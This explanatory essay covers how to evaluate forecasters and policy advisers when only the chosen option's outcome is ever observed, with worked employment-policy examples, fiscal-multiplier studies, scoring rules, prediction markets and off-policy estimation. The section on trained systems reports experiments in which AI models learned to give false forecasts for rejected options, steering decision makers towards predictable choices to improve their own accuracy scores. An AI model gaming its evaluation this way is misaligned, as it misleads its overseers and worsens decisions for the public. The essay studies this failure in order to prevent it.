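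The adjustment raised the number of consistent projections from 10 to 14 out of 17, but it made some projections look worse. Five became consistent, and one from 1970 stopped being consistent. Several models of the 1970s left out the heat that the oceans absorb, so they warmed too much for a given forcing. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. These errors offset each other, which made the temperature projections fairly accurate. Average skill against a forecast of no change was 0.69 both before and after the adjustment. Some of the rise from 10 to 14 may be due to uncertainty in past forcing, which widens the confidence intervals and makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent.

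A ministry that re-ran only its adviser's failed forecasts would therefore overrate the adviser. It would find excuses for some bad forecasts and miss the accurate ones that came from two offsetting mistakes.

The climate shortcut also works only if warming is roughly proportional to forcing. It failed for one of Hansen's scenarios, in which forcing stayed about constant after 2000. The ministry would have a similar problem if the first ten coaching places in a district did more good than the next ten.

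### Comparing the surprises with the size of the policy

With enough cases, evaluators can estimate the error in the assumed effect directly. Suppose districts plan anything from no coaching places to 20 per 100 jobseekers. The evaluators plot each district's surprise against its planned places and fit a straight line by least squares. The slope of that line is the covariance of the surprise with p, divided by the variance of p. If m and M are the same in every district, putting in the formula for the surprise gives

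slope = (m − M) + [Cov(p, b − B) + m·Cov(p, d − p) + Cov(p, c)] / Var(p).

The term in square brackets is zero if the number of planned places is unrelated to errors about conditions, to gaps in delivery and to luck. That leaves m − M, the true effect of a place minus the effect the adviser assumed.

With the invented values, the slope is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If a recession takes four points off every district and every district delivers what it planned, districts with no coaching fall four points short on average, those with 10 places fall five points short, and those with 20 places fall six points short. The evaluators don't need to measure the recession, because it lowers the whole line without changing its slope.

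Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, applied this method to the forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where both worked. They studied fiscal consolidation, meaning spending cuts and tax rises to reduce a government's deficit. The fiscal multiplier is the percentage of output a country loses for each consolidation equal to 1% of GDP. Many European governments announced large consolidations in 2010, while economists disagreed sharply about how much these would reduce output. Some thought restored confidence could outweigh the damage.

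For 26 European economies, Blanchard and Leigh regressed actual minus forecast growth over 2010 and 2011 on the fiscal consolidation that the IMF had forecast in April 2010. The slope was −1.095, with a t-statistic of −4.3. For each extra 1% of GDP of planned consolidation, output was about 1% lower than forecast. Because consolidation lowers output, the slope equals the assumed multiplier minus the true one. Blanchard and Leigh concluded that forecasters had underestimated the multiplier by about one.

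To calculate the true multiplier from this difference, they needed to know what the forecasters had assumed. IMF forecasters do not usually write down a multiplier, but Blanchard and Leigh argued from earlier studies that the implicit figure was about 0.5. The true one would then have been well above 1 early in the crisis. For 1997 to 2008, the same regression gave a slope of −0.077, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This gives some support to the method, since a flaw in it would probably have shown up in ordinary years too.

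### Objections to the fiscal result

With only 26 countries, one or two could produce the slope. CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau, reports the OECD's argument that the result depends on Greece. Blanchard and Leigh had tested this by removing Greece and Germany, which had the two largest policy changes. The slope shrank to −0.776 but stayed significant at the 5% level. Leaving out all five countries with IMF programmes gave −0.812. So the extreme cases account for some of the estimate's size, perhaps a quarter, but the slope is still negative without them.

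The OECD also offered a rival explanation, that forecasters had wrongly assumed the euro crisis would fade and governments' borrowing costs would fall. Such an error about conditions would produce a negative slope even with the right multiplier if it was largest in the countries that planned the most consolidation. Blanchard and Leigh found much the same slope after controlling for each country's debt and its default risk as priced by markets in early 2010. They objected to controlling for later changes in borrowing costs because consolidation could raise those costs by slowing growth, and the control would then remove part of the effect they wanted to measure. When they controlled for the later change in default risk anyway, the slope was −0.839.

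Gros and colleagues object that the regression does not account for whether governments carried out their plans. Governments with ambitious plans may be more likely to abandon them, in which case the gap between planned and actual consolidation affects the estimated slope. This does not seem to have mattered much for the 2010 forecasts. Blanchard and Leigh found that actual consolidation rose by 1.057 points for each point planned, so the size of a plan barely predicted the gap. The objection is much stronger for the 2009 forecasts. Gros and colleagues found that planned consolidation explained only 3% of the variation in actual consolidation in the euro area that year.

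Adding the implementation gap to the regression hardly changed the slope on planned consolidation for 2010–11, which was −1.08 in Blanchard and Leigh's data and −1.18 with the European Commission's forecasts for the EU. But the gap also gives a direct estimate of the true multiplier, which was only 0.77 with the Commission's forecasts. For both −1.18 and 0.77 to be right, the forecasters must have assumed a multiplier of about −0.4, meaning that they expected consolidation to raise growth.

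The figure of 0.77 may be unreliable, however. Blanchard and Leigh had already warned that, over two years, governments depart from fiscal plans partly in response to the economy. If governments drop planned cuts when growth is weaker than expected, low growth will tend to coincide with less consolidation than planned, and the estimated multiplier will be too low. There is fairly strong evidence that forecasters were too optimistic about consolidation in 2010–11, but much weaker evidence for any particular value of the true multiplier.

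The result also holds mainly for the early years of the crisis. CPB repeated the regression with growth data from October 2015 and added two later periods. The table gives the slope on planned consolidation alone, with an asterisk where it differs from zero at the 5% level.

| Period | Blanchard and Leigh | CPB | Gros and colleagues, Commission forecasts for the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | −0.70* | −0.67* | −0.46 |
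| 2010–11 | −1.10* | −1.31* | −1.15* |
| 2011–12 | −0.47 | −0.48 | 0.14 |
| 2012–13 | −0.36* | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| 2013–14 | | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 2014–15 | | 0.04 | 1.92 |

Blanchard and Leigh had to use newer forecasts in place of growth data that did not exist yet, so their figures for the last two periods were provisional. They suggested that the slope might have weakened because forecasters had learned from their mistakes, or because multipliers had fallen as credit became easier to get. The regression cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures only the difference between the true and assumed multipliers. A slope of zero means that forecasters had the effect about right on average, not that consolidation had stopped reducing output.

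### What the slope requires

The derivation assumes that the effect is the same in every case. Gros and colleagues doubt this for Europe, where the financial crisis hit some countries' banks far harder than others'. Differences in the effect matter most to the employment ministry, because the choice of districts depends on them. A single line fitted to all the districts could have a slope of −0.1 whether the error is −0.1 per place everywhere, or −0.2 in type B and zero in type A. Evaluators would need to fit a separate line for each type, each based on fewer districts.

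The evaluators also need the size of the policy to be unrelated to other shocks, and an adviser's recommendations can easily break this condition. Suppose the ministry follows advice to give 20 places per 100 jobseekers to every type B district and none to any type A district. The adviser correctly estimates that coaching adds 0.3 points per place. A recession then takes two points off type A districts and six off type B, and the adviser predicted neither drop. The slope of the forecast errors against places is (−6 + 2) / 20 = −0.2. The evaluators would conclude that a coaching place adds 0.1 points, a third of the true effect.

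Controlling for district type cannot fix this regression, because every district of a given type has the same number of places. The ministry would have to vary the number of places within each type for reasons unrelated to the local economies' prospects. It could assign the numbers by lottery or by something administrative and arbitrary, such as the order in which old contracts expire.

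## What a score on the adopted policy leaves untested

The adviser can get every checkable forecast right and still have recommended the worse plan, even if the economy is predictable, the ministry delivers all the coaching and there is no bad luck in the first year. The table gives the share of jobseekers who would really be in work after a year, followed by the adviser's forecast of that share.

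| District type | True, no coaching | True, with coaching | Forecast, no coaching | Forecast, with coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 62% | 50% | 62% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 40% | 40% |

The adviser forecasts that coaching will add 12 points in type A and nothing in type B, so it recommends coaching the type A districts, and the ministry agrees. A year later 62% of jobseekers are in work in type A and 40% in type B, exactly as forecast, for an average of 51%. If the ministry had coached type B instead, the shares would have been 60% and 50%, an average of 55%, so the advice left four fewer people in work for every 100 jobseekers.

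The forecasts for type A without coaching and type B with coaching were both ten points too low, but the ministry did neither, so the usual checks would find nothing wrong. The adviser beats a forecast of "no change", which would have missed type A by two points. Regressing surprises on coaching places gives a slope of zero, as it would if the assumed effects were right.

If 60% of type A jobseekers were in work last year, an official might question the 50% forecast. But the adviser could have predicted a slump in those districts that coaching would offset, and the 62% result would then make the programme look very successful.

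A more accurate adviser would not score better either. If it forecast all four shares correctly, it would recommend type B, and its two checkable forecasts would also be exactly right. Evaluators who treated the shares as probabilities for individual jobseekers would give it a slightly worse Brier score, 0.245 against 0.238, because an outcome with a 50% chance is harder to predict than one with a 62% chance.

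### Why no scoring rule can fix this

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) distinguishes two ways a conditional forecast can be correct. Such a forecast gives a distribution of outcomes F(a) for each option a, and the true distribution is P(a). The forecast is observationally correct if F(a) = P(a) for every option that might be adopted once the forecaster has reported, and counterfactually correct if F(a) = P(a) for every option that then has no chance of adoption. The ministry's adviser met the first condition but not the second.

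The adviser's forecasts partly determine which forecasts can be checked. If the adviser had forecast a large effect in type B, the ministry would have coached type B, and a different pair of forecasts could have been checked.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can also reward honesty about the rejected option if the decision maker always adopts the option with the best forecast. Boeken and colleagues generalise the result. To see why it holds, suppose option 1 has a 50% chance of success in two possible worlds, while option 2 has a 30% chance in the first and a 40% chance in the second. An honest forecaster reports (50%, 30%) in the first world and (50%, 40%) in the second.

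For only honest reporting to earn the highest expected score, (50%, 30%) must have a higher expected score than (50%, 40%) in the first world and a lower one in the second. But both reports lead to the adoption of option 1, which succeeds equally often in both worlds. Each report's expected score is therefore the same in both worlds, and no scoring rule can make the ranking of the two reports reverse. A rule could deduct points for a low forecast on the rejected option, but it would deduct them whether or not the forecast was accurate.

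The argument holds only if the rejected option has no chance of being adopted. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) places the breakdown in the same case, when the decision maker always follows the advice and sees only the chosen option's outcome. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) notes that decision rules preserve the incentive for honesty if they give every option some chance of adoption. Under such a rule, the ministry has to make some decisions at random.

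Evaluators can also check more forecasts if the minister sometimes overrules the adviser. If she had given coaching to ten type B districts despite the advice, evaluators might have seen about 50% in work there, compared with a forecast of 40%. But they would need to know how she chose the ten. If she picked districts where a large employer was about to open, the 50% would be weak evidence about the effect of coaching.

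### The pull towards predictable options

The adviser's mistakes so far have been honest, but scoring can also reward it for lying. Othman and Sandholm's main result is about a requirement weaker than full honesty: the decision maker must end up with the best option and a true forecast for it, and the forecaster must gain nothing by lying about the other options. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee this when the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. Symmetric rules, which include the Brier and logarithmic scores, treat all outcomes alike, so swapping the labels "success" and "failure" would change nothing.

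In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, one option has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. If the forecaster reports both truthfully, the decision maker adopts the better option and the expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the better option, the decision maker adopts the other one. Only the true 25% forecast is then scored, so the expected score improves to 0.19, and nobody checks the false 20% because the better option was not adopted.

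Under any scoring rule, including the Brier score, the expected score for a fixed report changes in a straight line as the true probability changes. Different reports give different lines, and an honest forecaster always gets the best one available. If higher scores are better, the honest forecaster's expected score is therefore a curve that bends upwards at both ends. When the rule treats both outcomes alike, the curve is lowest at 50%, so an honest forecaster expects the worst score on an even chance, however good the outcome would be for the public.

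A ministry might have to choose between an ambitious programme with a 50% chance of lifting a weak district over its employment threshold and a token one with a 5% chance. If the adviser forecasts both chances correctly, its expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.25 if the ministry adopts the ambitious programme and 0.0475 if it adopts the token one. An adviser rewarded for accuracy would therefore do best to forecast 3% for the ambitious programme, so that the ministry chooses the token one. The token programme would probably fail, and the adviser would have an excellent record because its false forecast for the ambitious programme would never be tested.

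Sometimes the forecast for the adopted option is false as well. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) gives a case where true forecasts of 50% and 25% get an expected score of 0.25, while reporting 40% for both gets 0.21, and lower scores are better. This could happen if a ministry adopted a cheap programme whenever its forecast chance of success reached 40%. If the programme's true chance was 25%, an adviser could improve its expected score by reporting 40%, because the penalty for a modestly exaggerated forecast would be smaller than the penalty for correctly forecasting the alternative's even chance.

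### Do trained systems learn to do this?

An AI system does not necessarily act on every incentive its scoring creates, but there is experimental evidence that a model can learn to act on this one. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) trained models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A simulated decision maker read the model's forecast for each action and tended to choose the actions with the highest forecast value. The training rewarded accuracy on the chosen action. Hudson also deliberately let the training take account of how each forecast affected the choice, so a model could improve its score by changing the decision.

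The models learned to do so, and became more accurate than the comparison models on whichever action the decision maker chose. Their average accuracy over all eight actions rose at first, then fell sharply at about the point where the decision maker's results stopped improving. An evaluator who looked only at the chosen actions would have preferred these models to the honest ones.

Hudson built the incentive into the training, so the experiment shows that models can learn this behaviour, but not how often ordinary training produces it. A system trained only to predict past outcomes cannot change those outcomes, so its training doesn't reward steering directly. Models that had learned to steer did so less once Hudson removed the link to the decision from their training.

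Hudson lists several ways the behaviour might still arise unintentionally. A model might search over possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. It might learn from historical data and then generalise badly when it can influence the outcome. Or developers might select for the behaviour, which seems the most relevant case for the ministry. If the ministry tries ten versions of an adviser and keeps the one with the best live record, it will tend to favour versions that recommend predictable policies, even if no version was trained to do that.

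### Changing what the adviser is rewarded for

Paying for results removes the pull. If the adviser's reward is the value of the outcome to the public, it gains most when the ministry adopts the best option. This rule is not symmetric, because it prefers success to failure. On its own it gives little reason to be precise, since any forecast that leads to the right choice earns the same. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small reward for accuracy:

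score = value of outcome + weight × accuracy.

The weight on accuracy must be smaller than the gap in expected value between any two options. Suppose a success in the earlier 50% and 25% options is worth 1, and accuracy is 1 minus the Brier score. With a weight of 0.2, honest advice scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, and steering towards the predictable option scores 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.41. But the ministry must put a number on every outcome it cares about, which Hudson considers hard enough to look for an alternative.

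Evaluators could instead subtract the part of the penalty that no forecaster could have avoided. For the Brier score this is p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. They don't know p, but if the ministry adopts the same option in n similar districts and a fraction r of them succeed, they can score a forecast f by

(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

Boeken and colleagues show that this is right on average, because the second term cancels the error that chance introduces into r. An honest forecast then has an expected penalty of zero whether or not the option is predictable, so steering gains nothing. But the method assumes that the districts' outcomes are independent, which they would not be in a national recession.

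Hudson's solution is to make advisers compete. Each adviser's reward is its accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals. Persuading the ministry to adopt a predictable option raises every adviser's accuracy score, so no adviser gains an advantage from it. The proof assumes that every adviser knows the true probabilities. In the experiments, this training prevented steering even when the competing forecasts differed, and it reduced steering in models that had already learned to do it.

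None of these schemes would have caught the employment adviser's mistake. The adviser sincerely forecast that coaching would do nothing in type B. Under payment by results, it would receive the reward for 51% in work, with no sign that 55% was possible. Its corrected penalty would average zero, the same as a perfect adviser's. A competing adviser could expose the mistake by correctly forecasting 50% for type B with coaching, but two advisers built on the same language model and trained on the same records could easily share the error.

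### Bail and other selective labels

Statisticians and economists have long studied a related problem. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, describe selective labels as outcomes that exist in the data only for selected people. For instance, a lender finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan. The standard example, which Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) helped make familiar, is a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A risk tool forecasts whether the defendant would miss the court date or commit a new crime. Only released defendants can do either, so nobody can check the forecasts for the rest.

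The tool could therefore be badly wrong about the people it harms most. If it rates a group as dangerous and judges detain all of them, there are no outcomes from released members that could show the rating was wrong. Liu, Molinari and Velez point out that accuracy figures calculated from the observed cases may be too high for this reason. This is also a problem for regulators, because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and a developer could document high accuracy without any evidence about the people detained on its system's advice.

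Selective labels can also make a good forecast look bad. Consider 100 defendants with identical records, 40 of whom would miss their court date if released. The tool correctly gives each of them a 40% risk. The judge, who can see them in person, releases the 50 who seem more reliable, and 10 of them miss their date. The observed rate is 20%, half the forecast, so an evaluator might conclude that the tool overestimates the risk. But 30 of the 50 detained defendants would have missed their date if released. If the developers cut the forecast to 20% and the court then released everyone with that record, twice as many people as predicted would miss their date.

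Decisions can depend on information that is missing from the data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a judge's impression of a defendant's demeanour. Ministers also have such information, for example from a private conversation with a mayor about how well a district is run. If they use it to send programmes to districts they expect to do well, the outcomes there will not show how the programmes would have done elsewhere.

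The bail problem is easier than the ministry's in one respect. A detained defendant cannot miss a court date by choice, so evaluators largely know what detention would have done to that risk among the people who were released. Almost all the missing information is about how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The ministry knows neither what a rejected policy would have done nor what would have happened without an adopted one. Supervised release, in which a court releases a defendant under conditions such as electronic monitoring or attendance at a support programme, is closer to the ministry's case. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe its effect on reoffending as unclear, so evaluators would need to estimate reoffending both with and without it.

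### Can a betting market do better?

A ministry that distrusts a single adviser might use a conditional prediction market, in which people trade contracts on an outcome and the organisers cancel every trade and refund the money if a stated condition isn't met. The ministry could run one market on national employment if it coaches type A and another on national employment if it coaches type B. Under futarchy, a system of government proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, it would adopt the plan whose market had the higher price. People have long disputed whether this works.

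Critics argue that the prices measure the wrong thing. A conditional price estimates the outcome in cases where the ministry adopts a plan, but the ministry wants to know what the plan would cause. The two can favour different plans. Suppose, as before, that coaching type A leads to an average of 51% in work and coaching type B to 55%, but that a strong economy adds five points to either figure and a weak one subtracts five. The minister has a confidential economic forecast, and she will help the poorer type B districts if it predicts a weak economy and the type A districts otherwise.

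Traders who know this will value the type A contract at 56 and the type B contract at 50. Type B is the better plan in either economy, but its contract trades six points lower. The traders have made no mistake, because the type B contract pays out only in a weak economy, and anyone who paid 55 for it would lose money.

Hanson accepts that this can happen and calls it decision selection bias. His post of that name gives an example in which speculators' prices favour keeping a chief executive when their best information favours dismissal. But he designed it as a worst case, and argues that such reversals are rare. He says the gap arises only when the decision uses information that the market prices don't contain. The ministry should therefore follow the prices, or let officials who know more trade in the market. It should also announce when it will decide, and measure the prices over a short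 period just before then.

This works in the example. If the minister publishes her forecast before trading ends, the prices become 46 for type A and 50 for type B in a weak economy, and 56 and 60 in a strong one. Type B has the higher price in both cases.

The critics reply that letting the market decide does not remove the problem, because traders learn from one another. Suppose a safe plan will certainly put 54% of people in work, while a risky one has equal chances of 60% and 46%. The risky plan is slightly worse, averaging 53%. But a trader who expects others to find out which result it would give can safely pay almost 60 for the risky contract, because it pays 60 if the news is good, and if the news is bad, the price will fall, the ministry will choose the safe plan, and the trader will get a refund. The risky plan therefore has the higher price before the news arrives, even though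 it is worse on average.

Hanson's short measuring period addresses this, since a trader who expects no more news before the decision would pay only 53. It may not do so completely, because traders rarely know everything the others know, and the final price could itself be news. Hanson has also replied that trading pushes prices towards whichever conditional estimate wins bets, and that a decision maker should use that same estimate. The critics object that he has not said under what assumptions this estimate would equal the causal one.

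A more recent objection is that the market can create the misleading correlation by itself. For example, an expensive programme might lower employment by one point in an economy that is equally likely to be strong (60% in work) or weak (50% in work). If traders come to see approval as a sign of a strong economy, and approval is indeed more common in strong economies, the chance of a strong economy might be 70% if the programme is approved and 30% if it is rejected. The expected share in work is then 56% with approval and 53% with rejection, so the harmful programme looks three points better than doing nothing.

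How long such a belief could last is uncertain. A rich trader who recognised that it was false could profit by selling contracts on approval and buying contracts on rejection until the decision changed. A trader with little money could not change the decision and might lose by betting against everyone else. Hanson writes that theory can only partly answer questions like these and that he hoped to run laboratory experiments.

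His condition does seem to be enough for the plan that is adopted. If prices alone determine the decision, traders learn nothing from it that they can't already see in the prices. A government would find the condition hard to meet, though, because ministers also have to consider confidential briefings, coalition partners and courts. Whether or not the condition is met, the price of the rejected plan is less reliable, because every trade on it is refunded. Traders can leave that price badly wrong without losing money, just as the employment adviser kept its perfect record while forecasting 40% for coaching in type B. Hanson suggests rejecting about 5% of approved proposals at random, which should give good estimates of what happens without a policy but could leave the estimates for adopting one biased.

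## Estimating what the other policy would have done

When the ministry coaches jobseekers in type A districts but not in type B, it learns that 62% of those in type A and 40% of those in type B are in work after a year. These two figures already put bounds on the effect of coaching, because a share can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

### Limits that need no assumptions

The effect of coaching on employment in type A lies between −38 points, if everybody would have found work without it, and +62 points, if nobody would have. By the same reasoning, coaching type B would have changed employment there by between −40 and +60 points. Economists call these limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski.

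Before the year began, the effect could have been anywhere from −100 to +100 points. The observed outcomes halve that range, leaving an interval that is always 100 points wide and always includes zero. Observing more districts doesn't narrow it, because that gives a more precise figure for the outcome the ministry sees but no information about the outcome under the other policy.

To get a narrower interval, the ministry has to assume something. The table shows what it gains from several assumptions.

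| Assumption | Effect in type A | Effect in type B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −38 to 62 | −40 to 60 |
| Coaching never lowers employment | 0 to 62 | 0 to 60 |
| Shares stay within their range of the past ten years (45–70% in A, 30–55% in B) | −8 to 17 | −10 to 15 |
| Both of the above | 0 to 17 | 0 to 15 |
| Without coaching, shares stay within 3 points of last year's (60% in A, 40% in B) | −1 to 5 | −40 to 60 |

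The true effects, 2 points in type A and 10 in type B, lie inside every interval. But none of these assumptions shows which type gains more, which the ministry needs to know to choose its 100 districts. The last assumption is the most informative about type A, where last year's figure is a good guide to what would have happened without coaching. It is useless for type B, because nobody coached type B last year. The ten-year range narrows the interval for type B only by assuming in advance that the programme cannot lift those districts above 55%.

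Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, also find that intervals without added assumptions tend to be uninformative. They narrow the intervals by ignoring uncertainty that affects both policies equally. For example, a hospital comparing two rules for choosing whom to test doesn't know the disease status of patients whom neither rule selects, but those patients can't affect which rule is more accurate. The ministry can use the same idea when two plans are similar. A rival plan that moves coaching from ten type A districts to ten type B districts differs from the adopted plan in only 20 of the 200 districts, so its average result must lie between 5.1 points below the adopted plan's and 4.9 points above.

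### Reversing one recommendation in ten

The ministry can observe some of the missing outcomes if it makes a few decisions at random. In this version of the example, it follows the adviser except in ten type A districts and ten type B districts, which it picks by lottery. The ten in type A go without coaching and the ten in type B receive it, so the ministry still pays to coach 100 districts.

| District type | Decision | Districts | Probability of that decision | In work after a year |
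|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coaching | 90 | 0.9 | 62% |
| A | No coaching | 10 | 0.1 | 60% |
| B | No coaching | 90 | 0.9 | 40% |
| B | Coaching | 10 | 0.1 | 50% |

Evaluators can now estimate what either plan would achieve if the ministry applied it everywhere. The method is inverse-probability weighting. Let y be a district's outcome, p the probability of the decision it got, and n the number of districts. The value of a plan is

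V = (1/n) × the sum of y/p over the districts where the decision matched the plan.

For the adviser's plan, the matching districts are the 90 in type A with coaching and the 90 in type B without it:

(90 × 62/0.9 + 90 × 40/0.9) / 200 = 51.

For the alternative, they are the 20 districts that the lottery picked:

(10 × 60/0.1 + 10 × 50/0.1) / 200 = 55.

The alternative would put 55% of jobseekers in work, compared with 51% under the adviser's plan. The ministry found this without adopting the alternative nationally. The weights work because a district with a one-in-ten chance of being included in the sum is counted ten times when it is included, so on average it counts once.

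The test, which reverses a tenth of the decisions, raises average employment by 0.4 points, because the ten type A districts that lose coaching drop 2 points each and the ten type B districts that receive it gain 10 points each. The adviser instead forecasts a 0.6-point drop in the average, because it expects losing coaching to lower employment by 12 points in a type A district and receiving it to make no difference in a type B district. The ministry can't know the true effects beforehand, so to run the test it has to accept the drop that its best available forecast predicts.

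The lottery also has to reverse enough districts. If luck typically moves each district's share by four points, independently of the other districts, the estimated four-point gap between the plans has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the ministry can be fairly confident that the gap is real. If the lottery had reversed only one district of each type, the standard error would have been about 2.8 points, and luck could easily have produced a four-point gap.

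The estimate also depends on how the ministry draws the lottery. If it gave each type A district a separate 10% chance of reversal, it might reverse 14. The formula would then give the share in work without coaching as 14 × 60/0.1/100 = 84%, even though every one of those 14 districts recorded 60%. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the number of reversals, or by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of districts.

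### The same weights for scoring forecasts

An adviser scored only on the adopted policy can gain by steering the ministry towards a predictable one, a problem that Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) also describe in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. The repair is to give every action some chance of adoption and then divide the score by that chance:

weighted score = score of the forecast for the adopted option / probability of adopting it.

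A forecast for an option with a 10% chance of adoption is scored a tenth of the time, with ten times the weight. On average, every forecast has the same weight, even if the forecaster's reports change which option is likely to be adopted, so the forecaster can't improve its average score by influencing the decision.

In the earlier case, two options had true chances of success of 50% and 25%, and the forecaster could get a lower (better) Brier score by falsely reporting 20% for the better option. The ministry now adopts the option with the higher forecast nine times in ten and the other one the rest of the time.

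| Expected Brier score | Honest report | False 20% for the better option |
|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| With weights | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The weights make the forecaster score better by being honest than by lying. Without them, it would still score better by lying, because random reversals would expose the lie too rarely to offset what it gains the rest of the time.

The formula must use the probability that applied after the final forecasts, as *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) specifies, so the minister must commit to a rule that turns forecasts into probabilities and then accept whichever action is drawn. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) identifies the main drawback: the decision maker must sometimes choose an action with a worse forecast. Making those draws rarer reduces this drawback but makes the scores erratic,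 because a single unlucky outcome counts a hundred times if its action had a 1% probability of being chosen.

The employment adviser made an honest mistake, so the extra outcomes matter more than the weights. Within a year, evaluators would see 60% in the ten type A districts that lost coaching, where the adviser had forecast 50%, and 50% in the ten type B districts that gained coaching, where the adviser had forecast 40%.

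### Withholding a policy, and the objections to lotteries

Hanson proposes cancelling about 5% of approved changes at random, which never forces a government into a policy it has rejected. His earlier idea, rolling two dice and letting a coin flip decide if both came up one, could have done so. *Decision Selection Bias* argues that occasionally cancelling a change does much less harm than imposing one that nobody wanted.

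In the example, the ministry would withhold coaching from five of the 100 type A districts. The adviser's forecasts imply that this would lower average employment by 0.3 points, but the true loss would be 0.05 points. The five districts would record about 60% employment, and the evaluators would conclude that coaching adds 2 points in type A instead of 12. This large correction wouldn't change the recommendation, because the adviser would still forecast no effect in type B. Withholding can show that an adopted policy is worse than the ministry thought, but not that a rejected policy is better.

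Any lottery raises an ethical objection, since some people lose help that officials believe would work. The objection is weaker when the budget covers only half the districts, because 100 of them will go without coaching anyway, and a lottery is arguably a fair way to choose some of those. It is also weaker where the adviser expects coaching to make little difference. If the ministry found money for ten extra districts, it could coach ten in type B without taking coaching away from any in type A. This test would reveal the adviser's largest error, and by the adviser's own forecasts it would cost only money.

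The political objection is probably harder to overcome. A minister would have to tell a mayor that the district lost its programme in a draw, after an official adviser had recommended the programme. If she exempts districts whose mayors complain, the probabilities are no longer 10%, and the districts without coaching are those whose mayors didn't complain. She should remove any district she intends to protect before the draw. The result then applies only to the districts that remain.

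### Using past records

A ministry that won't hold a lottery may still have years of records in which earlier ministers made different choices. Evaluators can weight these records in the same way, but they must estimate p from how often ministers coached similar districts, because nobody wrote down the probabilities. If they get p wrong, weighting alone can give a very wrong answer.

Doubly robust estimation protects against some of these mistakes. It starts from a model's prediction q of each district's outcome under the plan and uses the weighted records to correct it:

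V = (1/n) × the sum of [q + m(y − q)/p],

where m is 1 if the actual decision matched the plan and 0 if it did not. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. Type A without coaching shows how this works. The true share is 60%, and ten of the 100 districts went without coaching, so the correct p is 0.1.

| Method | Using p = 0.1 | Using p = 0.2 by mistake |
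|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 60% | 30% |
| Doubly robust, predictions of 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Doubly robust, predictions of 50% | 60% | 55% |

In the last row, the evaluators used the adviser's own mistaken forecast of 50% as the prediction, so the records correct only half of the error. The records correct all of it when the evaluators use the right probability.

All these estimates depend on overlap, which means that each option had some chance of being adopted in each kind of case. If ministers never coached a type B district, the records contain no outcomes of coaching in such districts to weight. The doubly robust formula still produces a number, but for those districts it is q, the untested prediction.

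Overlap can also be so thin that it barely helps. A common measure is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. Three cases with weights of 98, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of 1.04. Repeated decisions make this much worse because the probabilities multiply. If the ministry decided afresh every year and reversed a tenth of its decisions at random, the chance that a given district followed the rejected plan for five years running would be one in 100,000.

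### 500 patients, and an effective sample of two

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) shows how bad this can get. It describes a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a language model trained to imitate clinicians makes eight proposals, each pairing a dose of intravenous fluid with a dose of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. There are 25 possible pairs. A second model, trained on whether past patients survived, picks the most promising proposal.

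The evaluators tested the system on the records of 500 intensive-care patients who were not in its training data and had not been treated on its advice. The doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for the system and 0.667 for the clinicians, on a scale where death counts as −1 and survival as +1, with a small discount for delay. The difference was 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300).

But the effective sample size was 1.9. Each patient had about ten treatment decisions, and the system's recommendations differed enough from the clinicians' choices that almost no patient's full course of treatment resembled them. One patient accounted for about two-thirds of the total weight. At 47% of the decisions, the ratio between the two policies' probabilities was so extreme that the evaluators limited it to 20 or 1/20.

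With so little weight on the actual records, the estimate depends mostly on the model that predicts outcomes. A second method, which uses that model alone, also scored the system higher, at 0.685 against 0.567. Pei and colleagues consider agreement between the methods more informative than either alone, but they acknowledge that both use the same predictions, so the agreement is only weak confirmation. The estimate for a policy of treating patients at random was −1.498, which is impossible on a scale that stops at −1. At a second hospital, the evaluators kept the system's choices closer to local practice to increase overlap. The estimated gain there was 0.058, and its interval included zero.

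Pei and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call for a prospective evaluation before any clinical use. Other systems have the same problem. A simple model that only imitated clinicians had an effective sample of 2.46, because small differences compound over ten decisions, and they cite an earlier study with an effective sample of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions. They also explain that searching for the best policy makes the problem worse. A model that maximises estimated value tends to choose treatments that clinicians rarely gave, because the records contain too little evidence to correct an optimistic estimate. When they let their second model choose freely among all 25 combinations, the share of capped ratios rose to 92%. A ministry that used old records to search for the best employment policy would have the same difficulty, because the records would contain the least evidence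 about the most original proposals.

### What if ministers knew something the records omit?

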